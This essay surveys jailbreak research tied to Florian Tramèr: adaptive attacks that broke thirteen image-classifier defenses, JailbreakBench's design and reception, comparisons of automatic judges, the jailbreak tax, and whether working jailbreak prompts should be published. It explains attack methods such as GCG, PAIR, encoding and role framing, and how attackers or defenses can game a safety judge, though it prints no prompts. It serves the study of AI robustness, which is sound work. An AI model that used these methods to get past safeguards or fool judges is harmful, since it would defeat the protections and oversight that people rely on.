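# Florian Tramèr on jailbreak research and JailbreakBench

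## What is a jailbreak, and what had Tramèr already learned about testing defenses?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) give a mild example in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They asked a chatbot to write a vile letter to a neighbor, and it wrote a stiff but civil note. When they used a jailbreak, the same chatbot produced a string of insults. A rude letter does little damage, but the same weakness may exist for requests where the answer would do more harm, so developers want to know how easily their models can be jailbroken.

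Florian Tramèr is an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, according to the Foresight Institute's profile page, *Florian Tramer*. He and eleven co-authors wrote JailbreakBench (2024), an open framework for comparing jailbreaks. He leads the university's Secure and Private AI Lab (SPY Lab), which designs attacks on machine learning systems to find out how they perform in the worst case. Schmidt Sciences, which funds him, notes that he also co-founded Invariant Labs. This ETH spin-off builds security tools for AI agents, and the cybersecurity company Snyk bought it in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

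### The parts of a test

A jailbreak test needs an attack, a target model and a judge. The attack is a method for producing inputs, either by hand or with a search program. The target is the model under test, together with any filters around it. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. The tester runs the attack on a list of test requests, and the attack success rate is the share that the judge counts as successes. Changing any of the three can change that rate, so a rate of 80% in one paper and 40% in another may not show which attack is better.

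The tester also has to specify a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Carlini and colleagues separate two common cases. In the first, the user is the attacker, who wants forbidden output from a chatbot and has no need to be stealthy. In the second, the user is honest, but the model reads material from other people, as an email assistant does, and a stranger plants text there to take over its behavior (a prompt injection). The stranger may face tighter limits. Even a malicious chatbot user can control only the text of their own message. They cannot edit the hidden markers that the application places around it, a small restriction that mattered a good deal in the 2023 experiments.

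A transfer attack is developed on one system and reused unchanged on another, while an adaptive attack is designed for the particular defense under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of that defense and restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then change their system, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and they need a new one to test the changed system.

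Security researchers go to this trouble because they usually care about worst-case robustness, meaning how well a system holds up against the strongest attacker rather than a typical one. This also affects how they calculate success rates. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half of the test inputs, but on opposite halves. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds every time, so the worst-case rate is 100%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that did best on it.

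Worst-case results are useful even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. An engineer may want to know how a car performs in the worst possible conditions, even if they don't expect anyone to try to cause a crash.

### The easier case: image classifiers

Most of this vocabulary comes from about a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Write f for the classifier, x for the original picture and y for its correct label. An adversarial example is then a picture x′ with

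‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The first condition keeps the change small, and the second requires the classifier to give the changed image a wrong label. A common limit is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each color value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, so a person would normally see the same picture.

To find such an x′, attackers mostly use gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, but they apply it to the picture and leave the network alone. They choose a loss function L that is large when the classifier is wrong, compute which small change to the pixels would increase L fastest, take a step that way, and repeat:

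xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · normalize(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

Here α sets the size of the step, and Proj pulls the picture back inside the permitted limit whenever a step leaves it.

This is a much tidier problem than jailbreaking. Anyone can check by subtraction whether the attacker kept to the limit, and can also check whether the label is wrong, so there is no dispute over how to judge success. A jailbreak prompt has no natural limit on its length or strangeness, and there is no set of correct labels for what counts as "harmful". Text is also harder to search, because gradient methods rely on very small changes, which a program can make to a pixel's color but not to a word.

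So if researchers could evaluate defenses reliably anywhere, it should have been here.

### Thirteen defenses, thirteen failures

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defenses that had recently appeared at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. Tramèr was then a doctoral student at Stanford. The team got past all thirteen, cutting each defense's accuracy under attack well below the published figure.

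This result is awkward because the field had already learned to test defenses with adaptive attacks. In 2017 almost nobody tested a new defense this way, but about a third of defense papers did by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Most of the thirteen teams had therefore deliberately attacked their own defense and concluded that it held. Tramèr and colleagues showed otherwise using only well-known techniques.

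The original tests went wrong in several ways. One defense, k-Winners Take All, deliberately put jumps into the network to make gradients useless to an attacker. Its best version kept 50.0% accuracy in the original tests, which used transfer attacks and gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly disturbed copies of each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The transfer attacks were a poor check in any case, because they work well only when the system they were built on is very similar to the target. Even the best of them typically succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly refute a claim of 50% robustness.

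Another defense combined many small networks whose outputs worked like an error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and took the decline in accuracy toward that point as a sign of genuine robustness. But when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn any picture plain gray, and no classifier can label a gray square correctly 40% of the time when there are ten classes. The attack must have been malfunctioning, and the cause was a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing those steps and making a few refinements to the attack's search lowered accuracy at the ordinary limit from the reported 57% to under 5%.

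The most instructive case is a defense whose authors, in the view of Tramèr and colleagues, "seemed to have done everything right". The defense gave each class its own detector. After the classifier chose a label, the detector for that label could reject the picture as suspicious. The authors tested the defense with an adaptive attack that first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of detectors for wrong classes in general. Only the detector for the chosen label mattered, so the attack was using its limited pixel changes on irrelevant detectors. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at the start, targeted both the classifier and that class's detector, and repeated this for every other wrong class. This lowered accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

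That last error is subtler than running too few steps, because the attackers' loss function did not match their goal. Even a perfect search could have maximized the loss and still failed to fool the system. Tramèr and colleagues found versions of this problem in several papers. They also found teams reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one, and they put part of the blame on papers like their own. Earlier papers on breaking defenses had usually presented only the final successful attack, without explaining how it was found or what had failed first. Their paper therefore describes each attempt from the first reading onward, including those that failed.

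Thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for the field, because the team chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random. But the team fixed its list before knowing the results and reported every case, and the researchers behind twelve of the thirteen defenses replied and confirmed the findings. Not every defense failed completely. A second version of the detector system still had 37% accuracy after the new attack, down from 55%, though ordinary adversarial training (training a network on adversarial examples) does better than that by itself. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the underlying ideas may have merit, but that the published tests gave no good reason to believe in them.

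They also concluded that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. They call this an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem. Surviving a list of known attacks is therefore only a sanity check. AutoAttack, the best automated attack suite of the time, was run on four of the same defenses, and it only partly succeeded against two that the hand-built attacks broke completely. In 2020 they concluded that no automated tool could test defenses adequately and that a person had to design the attack for each one.

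### When the attack is too weak to tell

Three years later, testing defenses became a problem for language models too. People had used strong tools badly when testing the image defenses, but for text it was unclear whether strong tools existed at all.

Carlini, Tramèr and nine colleagues tested two then-leading automated text attacks, ARCA and GBDA. Each searches for a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes a model produce a chosen output, in this case a short piece of toxic text. The attacker could change up to thirty tokens within an otherwise harmless conversation. ARCA, the more effective attack, succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, when the altered tokens came after the user's question. It succeeded 61% of the time against LLaMA, which its developers had trained to chat but not to refuse. Against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained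 against toxic output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

Taken at face value, those figures are good news for safety training. They even slightly overstate the attacks' success, because the judge was a keyword search that counted any response containing the target word. In one case, Vicuna produced the swear word and then wrote that it was only kidding and that its programming required politeness, but the judge still scored the response as toxic. The authors found fewer than ten such cases among the responses they inspected, too few to change the picture when the attacks were failing anyway, but they warned that the definition of toxicity would need more care once attacks began to work.

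The numbers could have been low because Vicuna was robust, or because the attacks were too weak to find the inputs that would break it. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues used an approach from a 2022 paper by Roland Zimmermann, Tramèr and others. They gave each attack a problem already known to have a solution and checked whether it found one.

They built these problems by brute force. GPT-2 almost always continues the fragment "Barack" with "Obama", whatever comes before, but if an opening bracket comes just before the name, it may produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers put short token sequences, up to a million at a time, in front of such fragments, recorded what GPT-2 produced next, and picked out continuations that turned up about once in a million tries. The target words were harmless, since the researchers were only testing whether the attacks could find an input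 known to exist.

The problems were constructed so that brute force solves all of them, but ARCA solved only 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. When the researchers allowed ten times as many tokens, which makes the task easier, the figures rose to 30.6% and 9.5%.

Looking for a one-in-a-million input is fair when the claim is about the worst case, because an attacker needs only one input that works. One limitation is that the researchers ran this check only on GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have taken too much compute. They argued that GPT-2 is the easier target, so attacks that fail on it are unlikely to do well against a model with safety training. That seems reasonable, but they didn't test it.

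In the second half of the paper, the team attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, which let them go back to adjusting pixels by gradient descent. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases on every model they tried, and one of these experiments produced the insulting letter to the neighbor. The developers of one model, Mini GPT-4, had connected a vision system to Vicuna without altering Vicuna itself. Text attacks on Vicuna had succeeded at most 8% of the time, but picture attacks on Mini GPT-4 succeeded every time, so Vicuna's safety training had evidently left the unwanted behavior in place.

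This still does not prove that a text jailbreak exists for every such behavior. A picture reaches the language model as numbers that may not correspond to any sequence of words, so an attacker who can submit pictures has options beyond those available through text. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that better text attacks would succeed against safety-trained models.

The inference about testing does not depend on that conjecture. A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, since anyone can check the input that worked. A failed attack shows only that one particular search, with a given amount of effort, found nothing, and the known-solution test showed how often the searches of 2023 missed solutions that existed. A measured attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case rate, provided that the judge is sound, and a low measured rate is weak evidence of safety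 until somebody has shown that the attack is effective. Carlini and colleagues proposed, as a minimum standard, that a text attack should be able to solve problems whose answers the testers already have before anyone relies on it to evaluate a model.

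## Why was JailbreakBench built, and how was it received?

Jailbreak research grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and each team tended to test its attack in its own way. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) argued that the field had no standard way to evaluate a jailbreak, that papers computed costs and success rates in incomparable ways, and that many findings could not be reproduced.

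They define an attack as a search for a prompt P that makes the following probability as high as possible:

Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True], with R drawn from LLM(P).

G is the forbidden request, R is the model's response to the prompt, and JUDGE evaluates that response. Teams filled in these terms differently. Some used people as judges, while others used keyword rules, trained classifiers or a prompted chatbot. AdvBench, a popular list of requests, has more than 500 entries, but several dozen amount to asking how to build a bomb, and one asks for a music video, which a text model cannot make.

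The set-up of the model also affects how often an attack succeeds. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) later measured this effect in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They used GCG, a well-known attack that uses gradients to search for a string of text to add to a request. It succeeded against one Llama model between 71% and 85% of the time across set-ups that a careful researcher might have chosen, which differed in details such as the template for the chat markers. The rate fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

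The formula also leaves out how much effort the search takes. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, took 4,920 queries to find 82 jailbreaks of the Vicuna model, or 60 per success. GCG took about 442,000 per success. A paper that reported only the success rates, 82% for PAIR and 58% for GCG, would hide this difference. Query counts are also an incomplete measure, because GCG queries a copy of the model on the attacker's own machine, while PAIR can query a commercial chatbot, whose operator may notice.

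Jailbreak results were hard to reproduce because some researchers had withheld their prompts or code, and others had tested commercial models that the developers kept changing. In the first version of their paper, Chao and colleagues reported that GCG prompts worked 34% of the time on GPT-3.5. After they published the prompts, the rate dropped to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the model.

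### Shared prompts and defenses, but no shared attacks

JailbreakBench has a list of 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, and 100 benign requests for checking whether a defense makes a model refuse too much. Its authors wrote 55 of the harmful requests and took the rest from earlier lists. The benchmark also has a public leaderboard, a repository of jailbreak artifacts, and code that standardizes the models, settings and judge.

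The artifacts address the complaint about reproducibility. Each one contains the prompt, the model's response, the judge's verdict and the attack's settings. Anyone who submits an attack must include its prompts for Vicuna and Llama-2, which stay the same because people can download them. Other researchers can then resend a prompt, or give the recorded response to a different judge, without repeating the attack. For GCG, this saves hundreds of thousands of queries per jailbreak. Running a model through a hosting company can still change the success rate by one to three percentage points.

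JailbreakBench standardizes how researchers run defenses, but not how they build attacks. In its code, a defense is a wrapper around a model, and the wrapped model takes a prompt and returns a response just as the bare model does. An attacker can load the defended system by changing one setting and then develop a new attack against it. JailbreakBench has no template for attacks because an attack should differ with the defense, as the re-tests of the thirteen image defenses had shown. Submitters build attacks however they like and send in the resulting prompts.

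This arrangement makes adaptive attacks easier but doesn't require them. The dataset's documentation lists judging a defense only by existing attacks, especially the stored prompts, as an unsuitable use. But replaying those prompts is the easiest way to use the repository, and Chao and colleagues' own defense scores came from prompts made for undefended models.

The benchmark most similar to JailbreakBench is HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released earlier in 2024. It has 400 requests, also covers copyright and models that accept images, and includes attack code so that researchers can run the same attacks on many models. Shared code makes attacks easier to compare, but it also spreads bugs. Beyer and colleagues found that HarmBench's code and another popular implementation often let GCG use special tokens that a user could never enter. JailbreakBench is less exposed to this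 problem because it collects attacks as text.

In the first version of their paper, Chao and colleagues wrote that HarmBench did not provide jailbreak artifacts, and they later corrected their description of HarmBench in a footnote. The two benchmarks differ more strongly on adaptive attacks. HarmBench keeps the attack constant to compare models, while JailbreakBench lets it vary to test defenses.

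### Who did the work

Six of the twelve authors were at the University of Pennsylvania, three at EPFL in Lausanne, two at ETH Zurich and one at Sony AI. Patrick Chao, Edoardo Debenedetti, Alexander Robey and Maksym Andriushchenko are joint first authors. Debenedetti, who was Tramèr's student, is listed in the documentation as the dataset's owner. Tramèr is the tenth author. The emphasis on adaptive attacks fits his earlier work, but it cannot be credited to him alone because the paper does not state who contributed what.

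The code for JailbreakBench's website came from RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers that resist adversarial examples. Five of the JailbreakBench authors had worked on RobustBench: Debenedetti, Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce, Vikash Sehwag and Nicolas Flammarion. Tramèr is not a RobustBench author. Chao and colleagues acknowledged that their task was harder than RobustBench's, because there is no agreed definition of a valid jailbreak.

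The authors had also invented several of the methods they were ranking, which is an obvious conflict of interest. The six from Pennsylvania had created PAIR, and four of those six had created SmoothLLM, one of the first two defenses in the benchmark. The three from EPFL had created an attack that combines a hand-written template with random search. On Llama-2, this last attack succeeded on at least 85% of the requests from each of the list's three sources, while no other attack got past 6%. However, the prompts are public and competitors can rerun them. The authors also printed PAIR's 0% score on Llama-2 in the same table.

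### Should they have published working jailbreaks?

Other researchers had been reluctant to release their prompts in case people misused them. Chao and colleagues argued that most attack code was already public, so malicious users could make their own prompts, and that people could already find the information the prompts extract through search engines. They also said developers can train on known jailbreaks to make their models more resistant. They shared the artifacts with leading AI companies before publication, and acknowledged that not everyone would agree.

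Publishing the prompts made attacks easier, even though the attack code was already public. Anybody could download GCG, but an attacker needed about 442,000 queries to produce one working prompt for Vicuna, whereas using a published prompt takes a single query. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, suggest asking whether a release "materially reduces the effort, expertise, or resources required" to exploit a weakness. (MLCommons is an organization that develops shared benchmarks for AI.) By that standard the artifacts helped attackers, but probably only slightly, since the required prompts were for two small open models that were of little use to a serious criminal.

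The search-engine argument works better for general facts than for finished products. A web search will explain what phishing is, but it won't write a convincing email to a particular company's accountant. The argument also relies on a model being like a copy of the web, so it becomes weaker as models get better at combining and applying what they have learned. Maple and colleagues instead considered each type of harm separately. They scrutinized indiscriminate weapons closely, partly because the need for specialized knowledge is a barrier to making them.

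Training on known jailbreaks is useful, and the drop in GCG's success on GPT-3.5 suggests that one developer acted on the published prompts. But such training conflicts with the benchmark's other purpose. Maple and colleagues, who discuss JailbreakBench by name, object that developers can train on open prompts and optimize against open judges, which raises their models' scores without making the models more robust.

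They therefore keep their attack prompts, templates and code private, and offer access to approved auditors and researchers. They report that attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight open-weight models, but outsiders can't rerun the test or even find out which attacks it used, which is very close to the problem JailbreakBench was meant to fix.

Some secrecy seems worthwhile when buyers or regulators will rely on a score, because developers then have a strong incentive to game it. A researcher checking a competitor's claim, however, needs the actual prompts. The 2024 release looks defensible on those grounds, given the models involved, but the same three arguments would not be enough to justify publishing working jailbreaks for a much more capable system.

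### Who used it

Chao and colleagues presented JailbreakBench at an ICML workshop in 2024 and published the paper later that year in the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks Track. They say the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5 was among the benchmark's early users.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is evidence that JailbreakBench continues to be used. They built a system of AI agents that reads jailbreak papers and turns them into working code. They chose only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and reproduced 30 attacks that met this condition. One of these had a reported success rate of 88.0% on JailbreakBench's requests, with GPT-4o as the target.

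However, JailbreakBench did not become the single standard. To compare all 30 attacks under equal conditions, Fang and colleagues used AdvBench, the list with dozens of bomb requests. They used a commercial model as judge because it was the most common judge in the 2025 papers they had reproduced. When Tramèr and others tested twelve defenses in 2025, they used HarmBench for the jailbreak tests.

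Beyer and colleagues suggest some reasons for this. They say JailbreakBench and HarmBench both tried to standardize the field, but many researchers still write their own code because shared frameworks are inflexible, unreliable or too complicated. Universities also give little credit for maintaining software, so nobody can count on a framework lasting. In June 2024, JailbreakBench's documentation described the dataset as actively maintained, with no major updates planned, and its authors expected the community to do much of the work of keeping the benchmark current.

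Beyer and colleagues cite the random-search attack by the three EPFL researchers who co-wrote JailbreakBench as one example of an attack with its own separate code. This is not much of an inconsistency, since the JailbreakBench team asked only for the prompts, not for attack code in a common format.

### Small samples and missing attacks

Beyer and colleagues' main statistical complaint is that the field's lists of requests are too short. JailbreakBench's list, with 100 requests, is one of the smaller of the twelve common datasets in their table. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on new requests of the same kind runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. PAIR scored 50% against GPT-4 in the first version of the JailbreakBench paper, and the same calculation with 100 requests gives a wider interval of about 40% to 60%.

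This matters more when the difference between attacks is small. PAIR beat GCG on Vicuna by 82% to 58%, a gap too large to be due to chance. It beat a popular hand-written jailbreak by only 82% to 79%, which is no real evidence that PAIR is the better attack.

Short lists have advantages too, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. GCG at its default settings runs the model 256,000 times per request, so most university groups couldn't run it on a list of several thousand. Chao and colleagues kept their list to 100 requests to make testing faster. A fixed list of 100 is also better than letting each team choose its own subset. Beyer and colleagues found papers that had tested as few as 40 or 50 requests, often with little explanation of how the researchers had picked them.

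Another criticism is that JailbreakBench may make models look safer than they are. It has each model always pick the most probable next token, so that the same prompt gives the same response. Ordinary chatbots pick tokens partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt in the test can still sometimes produce harmful text when a real user sends the same prompt.

In slides for ICML 2026, Fang and colleagues describe a "growing coverage gap" in fixed benchmarks generally. Researchers keep publishing attacks after a benchmark comes out, and those attacks don't count toward robustness scores until somebody adds them. Fang and colleagues' paper names JailbreakBench as one of several shared resources before saying that coverage of new attacks remains a persistent gap.

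Their results show that testing with only an old attack can make a model look safe when it isn't. AIM, the hand-written jailbreak template that narrowly lost to PAIR on Vicuna, was one of JailbreakBench's original artifacts. It never worked against GPT-5.1, while a newer attack succeeded 94% of the time.

JailbreakBench accepts new submissions, so the gap depends on whether people send them in. Fang and colleagues try to remove this dependence by automating the reproduction of attacks, which takes their system about 28 minutes per attack. The reproduced success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. This average understates the error because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The typical error was 5.7 points, and some attacks missed by as much as 20. The system also runs every attack with the settings from the attack's original paper. Automation makes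 the list of known attacks longer and more current, but passing such a list is still only a sanity check, for the reasons Tramèr and colleagues gave in 2020.

### "Do not write that jailbreak paper"

Javier Rando, who was in Tramèr's group, doubted that the field needed most of these attacks. In his essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), published on ICLR Blogposts, he complains that jailbreaking has turned into "a new sort of ImageNet competition". ImageNet is a collection of labeled pictures on which research groups competed for years to get higher scores. He thought jailbreak researchers were chasing marginally higher success rates and learning little about why models fail. He pointed out that people who test robustness still use the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors. Rando thanks Tramèr and Debenedetti, among others, for feedback on drafts, but the views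 are his own.

Tramèr wants researchers to attack systems claimed to be robust, or to study new kinds of product such as AI agents. He sees little point in another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request, since everyone knows that both can work. His example of a typical weak paper modifies a known method and gains 5%. On a list of 100 requests, that gain could easily be noise.

The attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced fit his description fairly well. Eleven of the 30 put the request in a story, a role or similar context, and another eleven encode or otherwise disguise it. But the attack that succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 was one of the disguises. A new variant of an old trick may teach researchers nothing about the underlying weakness and still be useful on a leaderboard, because it may be the only attack listed that reveals how vulnerable a particular model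 is.

Rando reports that some colleagues said researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should share the responsibility. He agreed, but thought an essay like his could still encourage people to reflect before starting a project. Others said that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but preferred that newcomers work on more promising problems where possible.

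He disagreed more with the suggestion that the field might already be making progress. He wrote that systems had become harder to break in practice, but mostly because companies now surround their models with additional components that outsiders cannot see. Every system had still been broken in some way, and the growing secrecy was making it harder to tell whether anyone understood the problem better.

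## When does a jailbreak count as a success?

An inaccurate judge can make an otherwise careful test unreliable, so Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges before choosing one for JailbreakBench. They collected 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and had three experts label each one. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and the researchers treated their majority vote as the correct label. They also added 100 harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones, to see which judges would flag them by mistake.

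| Judge | Agreement with experts | False alarms | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| String-matching rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The string-matching rule searches for stock refusal phrases and counts a response without them as a success. The rates in the table imply that about 110 of the 300 examples were real jailbreaks. A judge that always answered "no jailbreak" would therefore have agreed with the experts 63% of the time, more often than the rule did.

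The difference in accuracy between GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B was one example out of 300, too small to decide between them. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as the judge because anyone can download it and keep using the same version, whereas GPT-4 is expensive to query and OpenAI can change it. Llama-3-70B often refused to judge harmful text when given GPT-4's instructions, so they first had to write a new prompt for it.

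The choice of judge may have affected the benchmark's rankings. PAIR beat GCG on Vicuna in the first version of the paper. In the later version, which used Llama-3-70B as the judge, GCG won by 80% to 69%. The first version came out before Meta released Llama 3, so the judge must have changed, but other settings may also have changed.

### A judge that defines its own success

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Position* that a better judge would not remove the underlying problem. Success against an image classifier is easy to check, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers therefore use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful, and its verdict becomes the working definition of harm. This is circular, and the judge can also make mistakes or be fooled by an attack.

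Comparing the judge with human experts makes the evaluation less circular, but only to the extent that the humans can recognize a successful jailbreak. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to say whether instructions for a bomb would produce a working one. JailbreakBench's judge checks for harmful content with specific details that address the request, so a detailed but incorrect answer can pass.

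The circularity matters most when a defense contains a judge of its own. Suppose a defense runs the benchmark's judge on every response and replaces anything it flags with a refusal:

D(P) = LLM(P) if JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = False, and a refusal otherwise.

The benchmark then applies the same judge to the output of D. That output is either a response the judge has already passed or a plain refusal, so the measured attack success rate is 0% whatever the attacker does. (This assumes that the filter also receives the plain request G. A real filter might receive only the attacker's disguised wording, and the defense would then score nearly perfectly.) But Llama-3-70B missed about six of the 110 real jailbreaks in the comparison. This defense would let responses like those through to the attacker, and the benchmark would record them as safe.

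Attackers can exploit the judge too. If a judge wrongly passes one useless response in ten, with independent errors, an attacker who tries 30 prompts per request and submits whichever one the judge passes would "succeed" on about 96% of requests (1 − 0.9³⁰) without extracting anything harmful.

JailbreakBench bars both attacks and defenses from using its Llama-3-70B judge. It also reserves the right to inspect submitted artifacts by hand and flag entries with many false positives. The ban closes the most obvious loophole, but a defense can still use a similar model whose mistakes overlap with the official judge's.

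### Willing but useless

Many earlier judges mostly checked whether the model had refused. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a translation attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. They wrote a stricter judge that scores each response as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

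A refusal scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the average of two ratings, specificity and convincingness, each between 0 and 1. A response rated 0.5 for specificity and 0.25 for convincingness therefore scores 0.375.

They compared this judge with others on 1,361 responses that five hired labelers had rated. On a scale from 0 to 1, string matching overestimated the human scores by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01. String matching's ranking of which attacks on GPT-3.5 worked best had a modest negative correlation (−0.39) with the human ranking. HarmBench's judge had almost no average bias here, although it gave many false alarms on the 100 harmless exchanges in Chao and colleagues' comparison. A judge that is accurate on one collection of responses may be less accurate on another.

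Checking for refusals has since become even less reliable. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave says developers now often train models to give a safe partial answer. If asked about making explosives, such a model might list licensed pyrotechnicians and add a safety warning. A naive judge would count that as a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a research organization that tests AI safeguards. Its testers count a response as a jailbreak only if it complies, serves the attacker's actual goal and covers points on a rubric written for that goal.

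Souly and colleagues also suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. To separate ability from willingness, they tested 37 jailbreaks in two settings where the model had little reason to refuse. They used Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower GPT-4o's exam scores and the quality of Dolphin's answers. A model still graded Dolphin's answers, and GPT-4o would have answered the exam questions without a jailbreak.

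### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax* (ICML 2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, with Tramèr as last author, tested real refusals without asking anyone to judge harm. They made models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then checked whether the jailbroken models answered correctly.

They made models refuse in three ways. They told the model in its system prompt not to answer questions on the topic, fine-tuned it on examples of refusals, or reworded mathematics questions to sound harmful so that its existing safety training would make it refuse. The system prompt made LLaMA 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of the mathematics questions.

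Let p be a question and y its correct answer. Write A(f, p) for the result of using jailbreak A on model f, and ⊥ for a failure to get any answer. The paper defines:

- Success rate = Pr[A(f, p) ≠ ⊥]
- Jailbroken utility = Pr[A(f, p) = y, given that A(f, p) ≠ ⊥]
- Base utility = Pr[f_base(p) = y], where f_base is the model before the researchers made it refuse
- Jailbreak tax = (base utility − jailbroken utility) / base utility

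For example, LLaMA 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9% of grade-school mathematics questions right. If a jailbreak gets it to answer 800 of 1,000 such questions, and 600 of the answers are correct, the success rate is 80% and the jailbroken utility is 600/800, or 75%. The tax is (93.9 − 75)/93.9, or about 20%.

Jailbroken utility leaves out refused questions so that a weak attack doesn't look like one that damages the model's reasoning. But base utility covers all the questions, so if an attack mostly works on easy ones, its tax will look too low. This could matter for many-shot jailbreaking, which succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test.

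Nikolić and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their five question sets were WMDP (multiple-choice biosecurity), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition problems) and two reworded sets called EvilMath and UnicornMath. The eight attacks were a system-prompt jailbreak, fine-tuning, many-shot jailbreaking, GCG, AutoDAN, MultiJail, PAIR and TAP, though not every attack was practical on every model.

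The jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, reached 92%. On GSM8K, LLaMA 3.1 70B lost 91% of its accuracy under PAIR, so only about 8% of the answers it gave were correct. The system-prompt jailbreak did not reduce the same model's accuracy, and fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaking reduced it only slightly. Since some attacks recovered nearly all of the model's ability, teaching it to refuse had evidently not destroyed it.

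Success rates did not predict the tax. GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often on GSM8K but had very different taxes. Harder questions did not consistently raise the tax either. On the hardest level of MATH, PAIR removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy, slightly less than on grade-school problems. The tax was no lower overall for the largest LLaMA model than for the smaller ones.

PAIR's result is surprising because Souly and colleagues had ranked it among the most effective attacks. However, they measured how specific and convincing the answers were, while Nikolić and colleagues measured whether they were correct. PAIR's rewriting can also introduce errors into a mathematics problem. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but that may not have prevented every error.

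### Bombs and unicorns

EvilMath was the most realistic test, because it relied on safety training the model already had. The researchers had GPT-4o reword GSM8K questions around harmful topics while keeping the numbers and logic. In their simplest illustration, "1 + 1" becomes one bomb plus one bomb. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded questions.

The rewording might itself make a question harder, so the researchers also produced UnicornMath, which replaces the bombs with unicorns or other harmless oddities. They kept an EvilMath question only if the target model could solve its unicorn version, and used accuracy on UnicornMath as the baseline. The control was necessary because LLaMA 3.1 405B got 95.1% on GSM8K but only 52.0% on UnicornMath, and somebody could easily have blamed that drop on a jailbreak.

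Against this baseline, jailbreaks reduced Claude's accuracy by up to 26%, even though PAIR and TAP each got an answer more than 99% of the time. The 26% drop is far below 92%, but the model, the questions and the type of refusal all differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much realistic safety training matters.

It is also unclear how well these figures predict the loss on dangerous requests. One mistake in a math problem makes the final answer wrong, while written advice can contain errors and still help an attacker. A novice, though, may not spot a mistake that ruins a long procedure. WMDP is closer to the real subject, but its questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%. LLaMA 3.1 70B starts at 79.2% on WMDP, so its tax can't exceed about 68% unless it does worse than guessing.

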